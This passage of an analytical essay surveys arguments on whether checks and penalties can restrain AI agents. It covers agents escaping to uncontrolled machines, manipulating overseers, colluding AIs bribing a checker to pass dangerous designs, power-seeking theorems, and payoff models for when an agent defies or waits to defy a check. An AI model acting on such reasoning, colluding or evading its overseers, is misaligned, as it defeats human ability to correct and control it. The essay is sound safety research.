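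Clark also considers "bypass", in which the agent arranges to run on machines that humans do not control. The switch still works, but using it no longer stops the agent. Later penalties do not threaten an agent that has left, so people have to detect the departure while it is happening. Bypass is a problem for Arbel and colleagues' approach, which relies on controlling an agent's computing power for leverage over it.

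An agent that wants humans to flourish cannot gain by wiping them out, but it may still gain by manipulating the few who oversee it. Clark guesses that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people out of a world population of 8.1 billion, or 2.5 in every million. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare, ruining the lives of all 20,000 would set back its goal by only about that fraction. Its kindness would therefore deter it only from manipulation that advanced its goal by less than that. In a community of 10,000 people overseen by 200 of its members, the fraction would be 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that manipulation harms only the overseers. It fails if the agent's goal includes everyone's interest in accountable government, or if the agent values having its errors corrected. Still, it gives designers of such an agent a reason to spread the power to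 override it among many people.

These arguments establish the direction of the motive but not its size. If the agent in the example behaves so well that the chance of an override is one in a thousand, it expects to lose only 0.06, so even a campaign that uses up 0.2 would lose it more than it could save. Overseers who intervene rarely, and only for good reasons, can keep the motive small. This is harder with a misaligned agent because, as Salib and Goldstein argued, it can expect to be retrained however well it behaves.

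### An interest that rival agents share

Many people hope to restrain AIs with other AIs, as Madison used one department of government to restrain another. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a version in which some AI systems criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, so that the whole might be safe even if no single system is. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

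Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) is a reply to that book. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The post points out that the constitution works only because politicians' ability to collude is limited. AIs may be much better at colluding. They might respect every check and balance among themselves while acting towards humans like a single, unrestrained government.

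Madison could count on officials in different departments having different interests, but even final goals as different as making paperclips and making staples don't guarantee that two AI agents will be rivals. An authority that can shut down both agents threatens both goals equally, so each agent has a reason to join the other against that authority, even if neither cares about the other's goal.

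The agents' common interest is narrower than this suggests. Each agent wants to be free of the checks on itself, but it may benefit from the checks on its rivals, since shutting down one agent leaves more electricity for the others. Two agents want the same thing only when one act would free them both, as when a single authority controls both their power supplies. If each agent were under a separate authority, they would have less reason to join forces. Humans may also be worth keeping as allies against a rival AI, as Clark notes in passing, though the rival could remove the humans anyway.

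### Why humans would be left out of the bargain

Yudkowsky thinks the alliance would form regardless. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and writes that the obvious equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and not with us. In point 35, he adds that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code.

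In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs molecular machinery, and a second AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs. Humans hope the checker will report anything dangerous. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. The designer does not need to know that the checker wants paperclips, because half a universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker examines how the designer reasons and confirms that the designer would keep its promise.

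Between humans such a promise would be worthless, since the designer could break it after winning. Yudkowsky answers that each AI can predict what the other will do and cooperate only if it expects cooperation in return. If the designer planned to cheat, the checker could foresee it. Accurate prediction takes the place of the courts that enforce human contracts. Humans cannot take part because they can't read a superintelligence's code well enough to tell whether it will keep its word, and they can't give it a similar view of themselves. Yudkowsky has added that if we could do this, we would not need several AIs, since we could bargain with one.

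A rough example shows how much depends on this trust. Suppose humans give the checker a reward of 1 for reporting a plot, and its share of a successful takeover would be worth 50. If it loses nothing when a plot fails, the checker stays silent whenever it sees more than a 2 per cent chance that the plot will succeed and its partner will hand over that share. If it loses 10, it needs a chance of a little over 18 per cent. Penalties help, but the prize is so large that humans would have to keep the agents very doubtful of each other or of the plot's success.

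One reply, based on Grace's account of law, is that AIs that develop gradually may grow up under human law and keep obeying it for fear of being the next to lose its protection. People who share Yudkowsky's view answer that AIs would obey human law only while they were too weak to do otherwise. If they found a legal system useful, they could agree among themselves on a new one that would take effect once humans were gone. It could protect every agent clever enough to verify the others' commitments, which would exclude humans. This answer depends on the sharp line between humans and machines that Grace warned against. It also requires the weakest AI in the alliance to believe that the stronger ones will not exclude it next.

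### The side that negotiates more often

A simpler argument doesn't rely on reading code or predicting decisions, which may strike many people as far-fetched. It starts with how powerful people who distrust and even hate each other often manage to exploit weaker people together. Oligarchs do it to the population of their own country, and rival empires have done it to the peoples they colonised. On this account, the powerful can do this because they talk to each other more often than to the weak and understand each other better, and loyalty has little to do with it.

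In one hypothetical case, two industrial nations want to colonise the land of a pre-industrial tribe. The nations are old enemies but have nothing against the tribe. A clever tribesman offers to guide each nation to the local resources, carries secrets between them, and finally proposes to help one lead the other into a trap in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, and the favoured nation considers it.

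Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet many times to negotiate over trade and the division of the territory. In one meeting, the favoured nation hints that the tribe dislikes its rival, to win a small advantage. The rival becomes more suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer is worth less. After a few more such exchanges, both nations know what the tribesman is planning. The rival makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations reach a settlement that harms the tribe. Nobody set out to betray the tribe, but it was absent from most of the meetings, and each one made the outcome a little worse for it.

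AIs could widen the gap between the two kinds of meeting. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* suggests that they may exchange their internal representations of a concept directly, without putting it into words, and may agree in seconds on terms that would take people days. The post also draws a comparison with cats, which have been very successful at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But humans still agree among themselves to have cats neutered, in conversations that cats cannot follow.

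In the colonial story, the tribe had no means of stopping the nations from meeting. AIs may lack this advantage while the humans who run them still decide which ones exchange messages and about what. The argument is strongest for agents that trade, negotiate and work together all day without supervision, which is also how they would be most useful.

### A jointly built successor

Even if agents agree to remove a check, the stronger may turn on the weaker once it is gone. A weaker agent that foresees this will prefer to keep the check. One proposed solution is for the agents to build a new agent that serves all of them and hand over their resources to it. For two agents with goals U₁ and U₂, the new agent would maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with weights that reflect what each of the two could have got by fighting.

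Suppose there are 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 from fighting and could have 50 from an equal division, so a successor that both trust to make that division leaves each 10 better off. But if one goal is simply more paperclips and the other simply more staples, a successor that maximized an equally weighted sum of the two would make only whichever took fewer resources to make. The agents would have to write a fixed division into its goal, or draw lots.

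An agent driven to keep its goals unchanged can still accept a successor with mixed goals if this would achieve its own goal better than a war would. Humans again have no place in the scheme, because to join it they would have to state their values precisely and check that the successor held them. People who could do that could build an AI with the right goals in the first place, and would have no reason to set untrustworthy AIs against each other.

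The AIs would also face considerable difficulties in such a merger. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* notes that their values will probably not take the form of an explicit utility function that somebody could copy into a formula, and that each AI may suspect the others of lying about the code they run or the data they use. According to the post, mergers of this kind are unlikely among AIs of roughly human ability, partly because engineers will probably not select AIs for modelling each other, whereas evolution selected humans heavily for modelling other humans. The post predicts a delay of unpredictable length before anything like a merger, during which humans might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values included.

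### What the objection assumes

The convergent drives explain why each agent would want to remove a check. The objection depends on four further assumptions to get from that motive to a successful alliance against humans.

| Assumption | Why the objection needs it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agents are far more capable than humans | They have to coordinate under supervision and then win | Humans may rely on weaker systems |
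| The agents gain by acting together | Each must prefer its share to the reward for exposing the others | Their goals may be direct opposites, or the contest may be close to constant-sum, so that one agent's gain is another's loss |
| Each agent can trust its partners | Otherwise each expects betrayal after the victory | Companies may hide their systems' code from competitors while inspecting it closely themselves |
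| Humans cannot join the bargain | Otherwise they could make a better offer to one of the agents | An agent that cares a little about humans may bring them in |

The assumptions about trust and exclusion both depend largely on the first. Superintelligences might be able to read each other's intentions while hiding their own from us, but there is less reason to expect this of systems near human level. The case against checks therefore grows stronger as agents become more capable, and much depends on what people could accomplish before agents become superintelligent.

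### Whether weaker systems would be enough

Yudkowsky and Drexler argued online about Drexler's proposal that engineers could prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems by varying the systems and restricting what passes between them. Drexler complained that researchers were dismissing a promising approach because of loose talk about what smart entities would do, when a claim that AIs will always collude requires something like a theorem. His own claim is weaker, requiring only that collusion fail in some arrangement of systems.

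Yudkowsky replied that no one should expect a formal proof, since among all possible sets of 20 superintelligences there is surely one in which a member would betray the rest. He doubted that people could find such a set with present training methods before it was too late. He conceded that he could well believe relatively weak AGI systems produced by those methods might be kept from cooperating, but he questioned what anyone would do with them. Somebody else would build stronger systems, he argued, perhaps six months later, and by then the weak ones would need to have accomplished something large enough to stop the stronger ones from destroying the world.

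Drexler agreed that this was the key question and thought he could answer it in outline. Systems that Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at limited tasks, such as engineering design, strategic planning, and exercises in which one team attacks a plan and another defends it. People could use them to build strong physical defences before any dangerous AI existed. The defenders could gather as many resources as they needed and restrict what was available to later adversaries. A stronger AI could then achieve little, whatever it planned.

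Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thinks humanity's chances, though still poor, would be better with a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem and has an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. AIs that monitor each other have to reason about other minds and about deception, the subjects he would least like them to master. The worry applies to any system that uses AIs to check other AIs, because an AI that learns to detect deception also learns how to deceive.

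The two men disagree more about how much weak systems could do than about collusion among them. Drexler's plan succeeds if AIs can build adequate defences well before they can combine against their overseers, and neither man measures that interval. Bayesian Investor gives even odds that Drexler's methods would provide enough time to find something more stable with the help of superintelligent advice. The post adds that the precautions require money and effort that ordinary software developers will not spend unless concern about collusion is already widespread.

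## The view that the drives predict too little to build on

Thompson thinks AI agents could have reason to trade with us, and Yudkowsky expects them to combine against us, but both assume that an agent with an unknown final goal will seek survival, resources and influence. Several people, most of them philosophers, doubt this assumption. If they are right, we know too little about such an agent to design checks that would restrain it or to expect it to revolt.

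Much of the dispute is mathematical. Bostrom argued informally for the convergent drives, and other researchers have tried to prove something similar. Their proofs make it easier to see how much a claim about most goals helps predict a particular choice.

### What the theorems on power-seeking proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states and the probability that each action will move the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's final goal. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always acts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

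Suppose a robot can settle permanently in a library, in a workshop or in a shutdown state, and values these at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A patient robot goes to the state it values at 3, so it accepts shutdown in two of the six possible orders and stays on in the other four. If it had nine alternatives to shutdown and valued all ten options differently, it would stay on in nine-tenths of the possible orders.

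Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They take any reward function and count the ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states. At least as many reshufflings make it better for the agent to end up somewhere other than a given resting place as make it better to stay there, and this is what they mean by "most". Shutdown is a resting place the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions give it reason to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions give the agent reason to keep away from the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's own score.

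They also define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of the best an agent could do from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent free to choose between two states can expect 2/3 because it takes the better one.

These theorems apply only to agents that act optimally and always know which state they are in, and real systems rarely do either. The result about shutdown describes where a patient agent ends up but gives little information about its route. In one of the paper's examples, gaining power is a detour that most reward functions do not favour. The theorems also give every reshuffling equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense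 of others. The theorems therefore support the survival drive much better than the resource drive, and these are the two that matter most to a designer of penalties.

### A random agent and the options it can reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks the same question without assuming that an agent's goal breaks down into rewards for each moment. In the paper's model, the agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that leads to one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice and produces a lottery, a list of the outcomes with their probabilities. The agent's utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Its power at any point is the set of lotteries it can still reach.

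Tarsney represents a designer's ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random under three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, every utility function is possible, and the agent cares about something, meaning there is zero chance that it values every outcome equally. Tarsney calls such an agent a random agent and asks what it will do when it can choose between two positions.

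In the simplest case, one path offers everything the other does and more. Suppose one path leads only to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the path with the choice. An agent that prefers A can get it either way, so it picks a path at random. Since half of all random agents prefer B, the path with the choice attracts about three-quarters of them. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of lotteries, though it is not certain to.

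The agent's choice becomes certain when the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one position leaves three outcomes equally likely, and a second lets the agent raise any one of them from 1/3 to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Any agent that cares which outcome occurs can make its favourite more likely by choosing the second position, so it will do so with probability 1.

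Such an agent would even take some risk to get there, but how much depends on its goal. If only one of the three outcomes is worth anything to it, the stronger position raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2. To gain that position, it would accept up to a 1/3 chance of ending with nothing. If two of the outcomes are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, its expected utility rises only from 2/3 to 3/4, and it would accept at most a 1/9 chance. A designer could predict that both agents want the extra power, but not how large a penalty would stop them from seizing it.

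Tarsney shows that several of the convergent drives follow from these results if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power would extend an agent's options in every direction if they helped with every goal, although Tarsney considers this a stronger idealisation than the other two.

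Real choices seldom fit either pattern, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Comparing such positions by the number and variety of their options, regardless of which outcomes they involve, works only in part. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, going down offers everything that going up does plus another lottery. Yet a random agent is no more likely to go down than up. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would go down without it.

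### Ten outcomes and two kinds of agent

Tarsney then proves, with a single example, that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent remove any one outcome, after which the other nine each have a probability of 1/9. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

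An easy-to-please agent values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. If it removes the bad outcome, it is certain to get a good one. If it boosts a good outcome instead, it still has a 1/12 chance of getting the bad one. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it a 1/9 chance of getting the good one, and boosting the good one gives it a 1/4 chance.

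| | Expected utility if it removes an outcome | Expected utility if it boosts an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent removes and the hard-to-please agent boosts. Tarsney's three conditions don't determine which kind is more common. A ranking that puts boosting first will predict badly if nearly all random agents are easy to please, and one that puts removing first will predict badly if nearly all are hard to please. A ranking that ranks the options equally will predict badly in both cases.

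If an agent values each of the ten outcomes at either 1 or 0, knowing how many it values at 1 would settle which option it prefers. With seven or more, it does better by removing a bad outcome. With five or fewer, it does better by boosting, and with exactly six it is indifferent. Alternatively, we could assume a distribution of goals. If each outcome's utility were an independent random number between 0 and 1, about 89 per cent of agents would choose to boost. But nobody has shown that training produces goals in that way.

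The designer of a check could offer an agent a guarantee against shutdown, which protects it from one bad outcome, or extra computing power, which may help it reach a rare good one. The convergent drives imply that an agent will usually want both. But the designer can't infer from them which to offer if the agent can have only one, or how much of one the agent would give up for the other.

Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Omohundro defended this assumption by arguing that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Tarsney doubts arguments that training must therefore remove such inconsistencies. An agent might also dislike seeking power, whatever it could gain by it. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to dislike seeking it. The agent would then still tend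 to seek power, but would not be certain to.

### Random desires without a drive for resources

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to separate the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom links the two claims, and predictions about behaviour depend on the second.

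Some people answer that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that it would bother to do so. Gallow points out that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so this answer assumes something about its desires. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi might object to any interruption, however short.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow assigns each possible history of the world a number for how well it satisfies Sia. These numbers all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. A history includes Sia's own actions, so if Sia could reach the same result by resting or by seizing a power station, those would be different histories, and Sia might like one and hate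 the other.

Given any two courses of action, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more, some are more likely to come out best, and Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. Sia's expected utility for an action is the average of the numbers for the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If an action has one certain result, its expected utility varies as widely as a single random number. If it could lead with equal probability to any of four histories, and their numbers all follow the same bell curve, its expected utility varies only half as widely. It is then less often very good or very bad, and so less often the best of several options. The effect can be modest, as in Gallow's illustration, where the three options have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best.

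A second bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, but can first change its desires in a way that would settle the choice. Changing them is better only if Sia values the one history this leads to more than either of the two histories otherwise available. If the values Sia assigns to the three histories follow the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so Sia is twice as likely to keep its desires as to change them.

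By the same reasoning, Sia is biased towards choices that lead to further choices. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia will probably wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, cognitive enhancement or better technology. An agent that favours having more choices may still risk death. Suppose Sia, an agent with randomly selected desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more of its possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so it will probably play.

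The apparent conflict with Tarsney's result about survival comes from different assumptions. Tarsney assumes that a living agent could get whatever it would have got by dying if it did nothing. Gallow's model treats dying and living but doing nothing as different histories, and Sia might prefer either. Which assumption is better depends on whether real goals mostly concern results or also concern how those results come about.

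If Gallow is right, the lever that Arbel and colleagues rely on most, control over resources, loses most of its theoretical support. Only the threat of retraining keeps its support, but a misaligned AI can expect to be retrained however well it behaves.

Critics of Gallow reply that comparing complete courses of action misses the purpose of instrumental goals, which is to put an agent in a better position for later. Suppose a building has ten open rooms and ninety locked ones, and a key by the entrance opens all the locked ones. A random agent's favourite room is locked nine times out of ten, so most agents will fetch the key. Yet a random agent is as likely to prefer the plan of entering a particular open room as the plan of fetching the key and entering a particular locked one. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is therefore compatible with a strong tendency to take the same first step.

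The bias towards further choices that Gallow describes already favours taking the key, since the key opens more rooms. Whether the same holds for resources and technology is still disputed. Gallow suggests that enhancing an agent's mind or inventing new technology may make the future harder to predict, in which case the bias against leaving things to chance would count against doing either. Nobody has worked out which bias is usually stronger.

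Critics also object to the assumption that Sia's desires for different histories are unrelated. A paperclip maximiser that likes a world with a million paperclips will like a world with a million and one slightly more. For goals with this kind of order, extra steel helps in almost any situation, while for Gallow's random desires it may help or hurt. The assumption therefore makes the drives look weaker than they are for most goals that people can describe. It may still fairly represent complete ignorance, but a designer who knows only that an agent's goal is orderly has some reason to expect more than Gallow's three biases.

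### From most goals to one trained agent

Most people want some money, but very few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Thorstad uses these differences to distinguish three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power. The strongest is that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that people who warn of catastrophe need the strongest claim but usually defend one of the others.

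The case for checks rests on a weaker assumption about an agent's motives than the case for expecting a revolt does. An agent that would like more computing power but would not rob anyone to get it resembles an ordinary employee, and the usual rewards might work well on it. Thorstad's distinction therefore weakens the case for expecting a revolt more than it weakens the case for checks. But Thorstad also criticises the method of counting goals, and this criticism affects both cases.

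One objection is that the theorem about shutdown suggests that an agent with harmful aims would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but leaves open whether the agent would have such aims. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might seek that kind of power for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the agent's situation. We could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. In the earlier example, the robot could settle in a library, a workshop or a shutdown state, and shutdown came first in a third of the cases. If we replace shutdown with eight ways of counting sheep, one of them will come first in eight cases out of ten. By the reasoning that predicted resistance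 to shutdown, we should now expect most agents to enter Dreamland.

If that were true, we could make AI safe by telling agents about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see that the eight ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. But then we can't count them as eight separate chances, or use the number of states to predict how likely the agent is to accept shutdown. Critics made a similar complaint about Gallow's unrelated desires. Both models give similar outcomes independent values, and their results depend on that assumption.

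Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Yet we wouldn't conclude that this person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing made some assignments far likelier than others. Thorstad expects even imperfect training to do the same for a capable AI.

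Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This one example supports Thorstad's claim that a capable system can understand an instruction without taking it to absurd lengths. It is weaker evidence about motives because, as the orthogonality thesis allows, an agent could understand morality perfectly, describe the right action and still want something else.

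Still, the objection is right that the argument for checks has a gap, because the argument applies a claim about almost any goal to a single trained agent. If we understand the training process well, we can predict the agent's behaviour from its goal and need the convergent drives less. Otherwise, the drives may be our best guide, but we cannot say how reliable they are.

### Tasks that end

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler gives a different reason for doubting that capable systems must share the convergent drives. He starts from the orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Such a system would gain nothing by protecting itself next year or acquiring a second data centre, and developers who train it for efficiency will tend to remove any habit of trying to do either.

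According to Drexler, the convergent drives apply to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A narrow subject such as chess is not enough to avoid them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky observed that an agent determined to play the best possible chess could want to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The task also needs a limit on the resources the system may use and a point at which it is finished. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks, including those involved in developing new AI systems, have such limits or can easily be given them.

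This would be mostly good for an institution, because a system that doesn't care about the future has no reason to plot against its overseers. But it also has no reason to avoid a penalty that comes after its task is done. The threat of suspension next week would not deter a translation system from translating badly today. The designer would have to prevent misconduct directly, by limiting what the system can reach, or influence the people who deploy it.

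Drexler adds that something like the convergent drives can appear in a whole economy even if no system in it has them. Developers keep useful software and scrap the rest, so the programs that survive tend not to break themselves. Companies compete to improve their technology and acquire resources. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way a plant grows towards light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent. A regulator could still use them by withdrawing licences from programs that broke the rules. Fewer such programs would then survive, whether or not any of them understood the threat. Arbel and colleagues rely partly on the same process when they expect careless A-corps to run out of money.

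How far Drexler's argument applies depends on what people ask AI agents to do. The legal scholar Noam Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This task has an end, but until then the agent needs money, access to the website, and to keep running. The agent could therefore have convergent drives that last as long as the task. A penalty could then deter the agent if imposed soon enough, but the agent could also have reason to avoid its overseers until the deadline.

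### Agents without self-interest

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises a more direct problem for checks. Economists and lawyers have long studied how one person can get another to act on their behalf. The usual tools include profit shares and performance pay, which tie people's income to the interests of those they work for, and fines for disloyalty. Kolt argues that these tools rely on human self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. A robot does not necessarily care about money, and will maximise whatever its makers programmed it to maximise.

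Developers might give an AI agent something like self-interest so that pay and penalties would work on it. Kolt warns that this could be counterproductive. An agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, so developers would have created the problem that the law of agency exists to solve.

A believer in convergent drives would answer that nobody has to build self-interest into an agent. Omohundro's chess robot does not care about money either, but it has reason to want money if that would help it win more games. Kolt's objection therefore applies most strongly to agents that have short tasks, cannot own or spend anything, or are too limited to see what money could do for them. Developers may still find it easier to give such an agent good instructions than to make it respond to fines.

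Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has bad motives, but an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may have met a situation unlike those in its training. In that case, a larger penalty would not help, because the agent was already trying to give the right answer. Hume's maxim helps an institution guard against knaves, but one that blamed every failure on knavery could spend its effort on deterrence when it needed better testing.

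### Near-absolute power and the crowded world

Tarsney identifies one situation in which these doubts matter much less. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its goal, so absolute power is easy to rank. Probably no agent could reach it, but an agent's expected utility changes only gradually as its options change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

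The two agents from the ten-outcome example show the effect. Suppose each can stay within the rules and boost one outcome, which is worth 11/12 to the easy-to-please agent and 1/4 to the hard-to-please one. Each could instead try to seize absolute power, which is worth 1 to both, but failure would bring the worst outcome, worth 0. The hard-to-please agent will try if its chance of success is above 25 per cent, while the easy-to-please agent will try only if its chance is above about 92 per cent. We can therefore predict that either agent will try when the chance is 95 per cent, but when it is 50 per cent the prediction depends on the agent's goal.

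Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try for it. But the drives may predict little in what Tarsney calls a crowded world, one much like our own, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there usually carries serious risks and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

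An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and the others' power does not reduce it. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to defer. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself will also want to weaken others.

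Checks depend on a crowded world. Hume's check on the House of Commons needed a crown with offices to give away, and Madison relied on several departments, none able to overpower the rest. Grace's account of law needs many agents that fear one another, and Thompson's humans need a second AI to move to. In such a world, the designer can use rivals and penalties but cannot rely on the drives to predict how an agent will respond. The prediction becomes reliable when an agent is close to overpowering everyone else, but by then few of the penalties still threaten it.

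Hume and Madison also designed checks for a crowded world, but they knew from experience what officials wanted. The designer of a check on AI agents would need a substitute for that experience, but this could be much less than knowing an agent's final goal. For example, to predict whether an agent would remove or boost an outcome, the designer would only need to know roughly how many of the ten outcomes would satisfy the agent, not which ones.

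## When obeying a check pays better than removing it

An agent facing a check can accept what the rules allow or try to remove the check and take more. Thompson, Salib and Goldstein, and Clark each analyzed a version of this choice with their own payoffs. A simpler version with a single agent shows more clearly what the better choice depends on.

Suppose the agent can keep a share x of all resources if it stays inside the rules. If it tries to take everything, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends up with nothing. Let U(x) be the value of a share x to the agent's final goal, with nothing worth 0. The agent defies the check when

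p × U(everything) > U(x).

If x is 1 per cent, the threshold depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value:

| How value rises with resources | Value of 1 per cent, compared with everything | The agent defies the check if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| As the square root | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Not at all beyond 1 per cent | 100 per cent | No value of p is high enough |

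The first two agents have insatiable goals, because more resources always help them. The third has a satiable goal, which a limited amount fulfils. All three want resources, so the instrumental convergence thesis holds for each, but only the first would take a 5 per cent chance of success. An agent that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay can use only so much equipment, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible can use everything there is. How fast an agent's goal is satisfied depends on what the final goal is, so we can't infer it from the convergent drives.

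The third agent is less safe than the table suggests, because it may doubt that it will keep its 1 per cent. If it expects to keep its share with probability q, it defies the check whenever p is greater than q. Bostrom describes an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be surer that it has made it. Such an agent gains very little by taking over, but it also risks very little if it is almost certain to succeed.

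### Carlsmith's conditions

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that an AI might find power useful and still not seek it. He thinks some of his earlier work was too vague about the step from finding power useful to seeking it. Even an AI that can plan and cares about results far enough ahead will seek power illicitly only if that is its best option overall.

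Carlsmith compares the AI's best illicit option with its best legitimate one. He considers the illicit option's chance of success and four attitudes. "Satisfaction" is how much the AI likes the legitimate option, and "ambition" is how much it wants what success would bring. "Inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying. "Failure aversion" is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

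Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Carlsmith doesn't put values on her attitudes, so the ones used here are invented. She values her present life at 50 and life abroad with the money at 120. Her scruples take 30 off the value of success, and getting caught is worth −40. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × (120 − 30) − 0.5 × 40, or 25, so she keeps her job. If she had no scruples and didn't mind getting caught, stealing would be worth 60 and she would do it. Even with her scruples, she would steal if success were certain, because stealing would then be worth 90.

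The simple model with x and p leaves out inhibition and treats failure as no worse than having nothing. Both omissions may make defiance look more attractive than it is. But Carlsmith points out that they matter little for an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and it can probably find a method that its inhibitions allow. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate it. Tarsney similarly found that near-absolute power would tempt most agents. For a weaker AI, we need to know more about its motives and options before we can predict a revolt.

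### Bargains that have to last

An agent can also obey a check until it has a better chance of defying it successfully. Suppose the agent values resources in proportion to their quantity and gets 1 per cent of them by following the rules. If its chance of taking everything is half a per cent today and will be 20 per cent in five years, it does best to obey for now and wait. Humans who understand this have a reason to act before then.

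In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this problem. Two parties divide a pot of resources, and fighting destroys part of it. If each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent, each expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, of the pot from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. Since war always destroys something, there is always a division that both prefer to war, if they agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep the bargain.

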